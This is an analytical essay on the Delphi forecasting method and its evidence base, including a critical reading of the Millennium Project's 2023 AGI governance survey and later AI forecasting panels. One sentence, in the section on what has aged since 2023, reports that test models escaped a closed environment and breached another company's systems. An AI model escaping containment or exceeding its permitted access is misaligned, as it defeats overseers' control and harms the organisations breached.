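Researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with known answers. In 1968, RAND gave students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, reported that the group median became more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, became less accurate on 51, and was equally accurate on 80. Of the 140 questions where accuracy changed, 64% improved.

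Dalkey's explanation is that people whose first answers were further off were more willing to change them. Those who held firm tended to be more accurate, so the group moved toward their answers. If everyone had moved to the median, the median would have stayed where it was. Moving toward those who hold firm improves the group's answer when they know more than the others. On a question like whether the UN should license AGI, they may just have firmer political convictions.

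The answers also converged faster than they improved. They moved much more strongly toward the median than toward the true answer, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. A narrow range at the end of a Delphi is therefore weaker evidence than the same range at the start, before people have seen each other's answers.

Two other RAND results fit poorly with the usual explanation of why a Delphi works. In one experiment, a control group answered the same questions twice without any feedback. Except on two questions, its answers converged about as much as those of the group that got feedback, and they were just as accurate, which suggests that much of the effect came from simply thinking again. In another experiment, giving some students a summary of the reasons behind the outlying answers did not improve accuracy. However, almanac questions give people little to argue about, and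 reasons may matter more on policy questions.

The broader record favours the Delphi over simpler methods. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments and counted which method came out ahead:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Other better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled individual answers, with no interaction | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
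| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. Their tally counted wins but did not measure their size, and validation studies were few, according to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review. They also noted that laboratory Delphis differed from the original design in important ways, such as the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received, and thought a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better. The review appeared seven years before Gordon and Pease's paper, so the wins it counted were for Delphis run in rounds.

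Tests can't show how accurate a Delphi is on questions whose answers nobody can check. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that in such cases "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise". Gordon thinks a Delphi is probably no more accurate about the future than any expert, though he knows no better way to collect and combine opinions.

These older experiments are also a reason for caution about using AI in a Delphi. At RAND, larger groups made smaller errors because one person's mistakes partly cancelled another's. Ten copies of the same language model would probably share many of their mistakes, so adding them to a panel could narrow the range of answers without making the median much more accurate. AI could also summarise hundreds of written reasons much faster than the organisers, but it might drop an unusual argument that only one panellist made. Wright and Rowe concluded in *Group-based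 judgmental forecasting* that changing one's mind after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinion has some protection. A sensible first test would be to give half a panel the AI summary and the other half the full comments, on questions whose answers will soon be known.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

The harshest attack on the Delphi came from RAND itself. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He complained that questions were vague, that participants made snap judgments on complex issues, and that organisers had no consistent rule for choosing "experts", whose answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He thought the apparent consensus was manipulated group suggestion. He recommended that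 governments and companies stop using conventional Delphis until experiments had shown the method was sound.

Olaf Helmer, one of the method's designers, called this a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. In 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Sackman was open to some of this criticism because he had not systematically compared the method with its rivals and, as he admitted, had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

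Gordon responds to the complaint about sampling by saying that a Delphi needs knowledgeable people rather than representative ones. This is fair, but it means that nobody should report a Delphi's percentages as though they described experts in general. Rowe and Wright's tally partly meets Sackman's demand for experiments, at least on questions with known answers.

His criticism of vague questions still stands, because it applies to each questionnaire separately and a general defence of the method can't answer it. The same goes for his charge about group suggestion, which fits Dalkey's finding that people's revised answers moved more strongly towards the group median than towards the true answer. Organisers can check for group suggestion in their own survey if they collected ratings before showing the group's answer and kept those first ratings.

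## How to read the 2023 survey on AGI governance

In the Phase 2 survey, panellists rated 41 possible rules for governing AGI and five models of a global governance system. Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 gave at least one answer. The Millennium Project wrote that the other 113 just wanted to see the suggestions, although the difference is 109.

Later descriptions of the survey overstate how many people answered it. On the publication page for its 2026 volume, The Millennium Project called it a survey of 335 people. The Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* says that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts assessed the rules and models. About a third of those people gave no answers, and no model received more than 190 ratings.

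### Who answered

According to the Project, 39% of participants came from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. The regional shares probably include people who looked at the survey without answering it, because they correspond to whole numbers of people if the total is 306 (118 from Europe, 66 from North America and so on), but not if it is 229, the number who answered.

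The published list has a little over 210 names. It usually gives people's employers but not their professions, so it allows only a rough description of the group. Many work for futures institutes or consultancies, including four at the Finland Futures Research Centre. Six, including Glenn and Gordon, list the Project or its Mexican Node as their affiliation, and others belong to organisations that serve as Nodes, such as the Polish company 4CF. Five work for the Spanish firm LKS, and ten South Koreans have no affiliation listed. Four people are based in Africa and two in India. The list includes few AI researchers, of whom Stuart Russell is the best known, and nobody lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an employer.

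The Millennium Project's invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), told readers that someone had recommended them for their experience. But the Project posted the invitation, with the access code, on its public website, and Glenn advertised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance*. Some panellists may therefore have joined without being recommended.

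There is a good case for a broad panel. The Millennium Project argues that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it. People outside that circle may also know better what governments will accept. One panellist pointed out that some countries would resist giving a UN agency random access to AGI code, and suggested giving it to national agencies that would report to the UN.

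The drawback of a broad panel is that its technical claims need checking. Another panellist opposed supervised computing centres, arguing that anyone with a fast enough home computer could develop AGI. So far, the most capable systems have needed far more computing power than that. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

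### Five models and two rankings

The panel rated how effective each governance model would be, from "very high" to "very low", with "50/50" in the middle. The Project ranked the models by the percentage of respondents who chose "very high" or "high". The last column of the table shows the results recalculated as means, with "very high" counted as 5 and "very low" as 1.

| Model | Ratings, from very high to very low | High-rating share | Low or very low | Mean |
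|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body working with a system of narrow AIs | 30, 60, 54, 27, 8 | 51% | 20% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI agency, with some functions at three other international bodies | 25, 60, 54, 33, 12 | 47% | 24% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 30, 54, 57, 26, 20 | 45% | 25% | 3.26 |
| Most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres | 25, 50, 41, 41, 23 | 42% | 36% | 3.07 |
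| UN AI agency with separate divisions for ANI and AGI | 25, 53, 63, 26, 23 | 41% | 26% | 3.16 |

The last two models change places when ranked by mean rating instead of by share of high ratings. The share of high ratings treats "50/50" and "very low" as the same answer, which hides how many people disliked the computing centres. Of the 180 people who rated them, 64 chose "low" or "very low", a share about ten percentage points higher than for any other model. The two-division agency had a similar share of high ratings but more undecided respondents. Anyone promoting the computing centres would have to answer specific objections, such as that they would attract hackers and that countries outside the treaty could build AGI anyway.

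The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the step from "low" to "50/50" as equal to the step from "high" to "very high". Gordon prefers the medians, which are "high" for the first model and "50/50" for the other four.

These differences are small. The first model's 51% comes from adding two rounded percentages, and the true figure is 90 out of 179, or 50.3%. If one of those 90 people had chosen "50/50", the model would have had less than half. If two of the people who rated the computing centres highly had chosen "50/50", that model would have ranked last by share of high ratings. Panelists also rated each model separately rather than choosing between them. They could rate all five highly or skip some, and between 179 and 190 people rated each one. The results show that no model had broad support, but they are a poor basis for saying which is best.

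### From ratings to recommendations

The panel rated the 41 rules on a scale that went up to 10, and the Project published only the percentage of panelists who gave each rule a 9 or 10. The Project then drew up recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. The table shows some of the rules alongside the corresponding recommendations.

| Proposed rule | Rated 9 or 10 | Among the recommendations? |
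|---|---|---|
| An AGI cannot turn off a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% | No |
| An AGI must identify as AI, never as a person | 74% | Yes |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% | No |
| Respect Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% | Yes |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international principles | 50% | Yes |
| Software inside every AGI for continuous real-time auditing | 29% | Yes |
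| A rich self-reflective and compassionate capability | 29% | Yes |
| Learn from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% | Yes |

Only five of the 41 rules have no clear counterpart in the recommendations, and three of those are about being able to switch an AGI off. The nearest recommendations are that an AGI should pause itself after unexpected behaviour and should not control its own power switch. This may be an editing slip, but the survey's highest-rated rule is missing, while the lowest-rated rule is first on the UN's list. The recommendations are better read as a catalogue of the questionnaire's ideas than as a list of what the panel supported most.

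The summary also states that most of the panel agreed governance must be both global and national, with businesses, academics and NGOs taking part, but none of the published questions included that statement.

A share of 28% or 29% doesn't mean that everyone else was opposed. If 29% of people rate a rule 9.5 on average, the mean is 8.4 when everyone else gives it an 8 and 4.2 when everyone else gives it a 2. The Project would report 29% in both cases. Hardly anyone may have opposed learning from weapons treaties, since respondents could think it sensible without thinking it vital.

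The comments show that panellists used the scale in different ways. One gave 7 to the rule that an AGI should distinguish between how people act and how they should act, calling it probably unrealistic but worth striving for. The same person gave 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score "makes it more likely those discussions will happen". Only the 10 counts towards the high-rating share, although it was partly tactical and the 7 also expressed support.

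Small changes in wording may matter too. The rule that an AGI must identify as AI got 74%, but a later rule that output must carry a notice that an AGI generated it got 60%. Different people may have answered the two questions, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, if two such similar rules can differ by 14 points, a ten-point gap between unrelated rules doesn't show much.

Some of the best comments were objections, but they had little effect on the recommendations, which still include Asimov's laws and a call for developers to prove safety and alignment. Asimov's laws are fictional rules under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. One panellist pointed out that Asimov repeatedly showed in his stories how inadequate and contradictory the laws were. Another asked what could count as "proof" of alignment, when people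 cannot establish it even with each other. A third thought "safety" was too vague and suggested starting with clear red lines, such as self-replication or advice on designing bioweapons, and requiring formal proof that a system would not cross them. This would have been more useful to a regulator than Asimov's laws or a general call for proof of safety and alignment.

### What the report leaves out

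The most important omission is the number of people who rated each of the 41 rules. The Project counted 2,109 answers in the whole survey, including written ones. The five models account for 920, which leaves 1,189 for the rules and all the comments. If each rating counted as one answer, each rule had at most 29 ratings on average. If each set of six or seven rules counted as one answer, up to about 198 people could have answered each set. So the 70% who favoured an off-switch could be about 20 people or nearly 140.

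The invitation encouraged people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with, and described the first two sets as more technical. AI specialists may therefore have had more influence on some of the rules than on others. The report doesn't break down its results by expertise, so readers can't check whether this happened.

It also doesn't report how many people returned to the site or revised their ratings. Without first ratings and arrival times, nobody can estimate the initial condition effect. In the trial by Quirke and colleagues, panellists left the great majority of their ratings unchanged. If the AGI panel did the same, the survey was more like an ordinary questionnaire with a comments page than a process in which panellists reconsidered their views.

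### What has aged since 2023

When the Project published the results in April 2024, it wrote that many experts thought AGI could exist in three to five years. By September 2026, people were arguing about whether AGI already existed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it did, but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition.

Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* collected several of the replies. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought no definition was stable enough to settle the question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also suggested it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

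Testing didn't settle whether Astra was AGI either. AGI Society reported that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the testers preserved its reasoning between requests. The foundation that runs the benchmark called this meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

The proposals that have aged worst are those that need a firm line between ANI and AGI, because a licensing agency could not leave users to decide where that line falls. They include the two-division agency and the rule that governance should distinguish clearly between ANI and AGI, which 49% rated 9 or 10. One panellist had warned that the definitions "may keep changing as time evolves".

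It is unclear which definition of AGI the panel had in mind. The report's definition includes an AI's ability to edit its own code and act autonomously. The invitation's shorter definition was an AI that can create new strategies for new problems at or beyond human level. Astra is easier to count as AGI under the shorter definition.

Rules that don't depend on whether a system is labelled AGI have lasted better. In 2023 a panellist proposed keeping an AGI in a controlled environment and requiring human approval before giving it more computing power or internet access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panellist's proposal has no rating because it was only a comment, but it is among the more useful things in the report.

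Expectations about timing have also changed quickly. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November he and all his co-authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

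The main reason was new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. The group estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even with its most aggressive model, it had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%. The new forecast could be wrong too, but readers can see what changed and why.

The published questions in the 2023 survey did not cover when panellists expected AGI. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate might seem effective to someone who expects AGI in 2045 and useless to someone who expects it in 2027. Asking for a date would have let the analysts compare answers from panellists who expected AGI sooner with answers from those who expected it later.

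### An earlier forecast, and panels that keep score

The Project did ask for dates in an earlier study, Work/Technology 2050, which took three years and used nine Real-Time Delphis, according to Erwin in *Additional Reading*. Daheim and Wintermann, in *2050*, analysed the first Delphi, whose 298 experts expected, on average, that world unemployment would rise from about 6% to 11% in 2020, 16% in 2030 and 24% in 2050. In its 2015 press release, *Global Scenarios and National Workshops to Address Future Work/Technology Dynamics*, The Millennium Project turned this forecast into a warning that the world would face "massive unemployment by 2050" unless work and economics changed.

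So far the forecast has been inaccurate. The panel expected world unemployment to rise steadily, but the rate is now lower than when the panel answered. It was 4.9% in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, and Lennon (2026) reports in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* that the International Labour Organization projected the same rate for 2026. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2020 and 2030 gives 13.5% for 2025, almost three times the actual rate.

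There are some excuses for the forecasting errors. The question, reproduced in *Unemployment Rates to 2050*, was what would happen if "socio-political-economic systems stay the same". Those systems are always changing, so a condition this loose could excuse almost any error. Unemployment figures also miss people in insecure or informal jobs, and the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 could still turn out to be right.

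Unlike the AGI report, this one compared panellists by expertise. Those who knew more about AI expected 14% unemployment in 2020, so they seem to have been further off than the whole panel. Splitting results by expertise shows where specialists disagree with everyone else, but not who is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute does more to check forecasts against outcomes. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall.

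The Institute's current AI panel, LEAP, answers new questions every month and publishes the kind of figures the AGI survey lacks. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers) and reported results for superforecasters and members of the public separately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP has also begun to repeat old questions, so readers can see how the panel's opinions change.

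The forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) can be scored. The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of a panel's accuracy, but dozens of scores begin to show whose probabilities deserve attention.

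A governance survey could add a few questions that can later be scored against events, such as whether the UN General Assembly will open negotiations on an AGI convention by the end of 2028. Panellists who did well on those would deserve some trust when they predict what governments will agree to, though not necessarily when they predict whether the convention would work.

### The survey on social coherence by 2035

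The Project's current Real-Time Delphi, on AGI and social coherence, is still open. Di Berardo explains that the study defines a coherent world as one where people share enough of a common narrative to feel that they belong to the same humanity, without having to be alike.

Recruitment is tighter than in 2023 because applicants send Glenn a paragraph about their work, which gives the organisers at least some evidence of their expertise. The invitation is aimed at futurists, AGI researchers, philosophers and social scientists, but is also open to other professionals working on AGI's social effects. It doesn't mention the diplomats, lawyers and politicians the Project wanted for the AGI governance survey.

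The later stages are also an improvement, because the strategies will come from the national workshops as well as the organisers. But participants in the Delphis that assess these strategies will again rate how effective each would be. Unless the Project publishes the full distributions of answers, readers will have the same trouble telling mild support from opposition.

Readers can check some of the answers in 2035, but only if the questions are about something measurable. It is hard to measure whether people feel they belong to the same humanity. It would be easier to measure the share of people who say in a regular international survey that they trust strangers, although this covers only part of the idea.

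The announcement doesn't mention keeping panellists' first ratings, reporting results by profession or counting how many panellists return. Counting them would be more useful now that the deadline has been extended, because Di Berardo has invited existing panellists to revise their answers after seeing how others responded.
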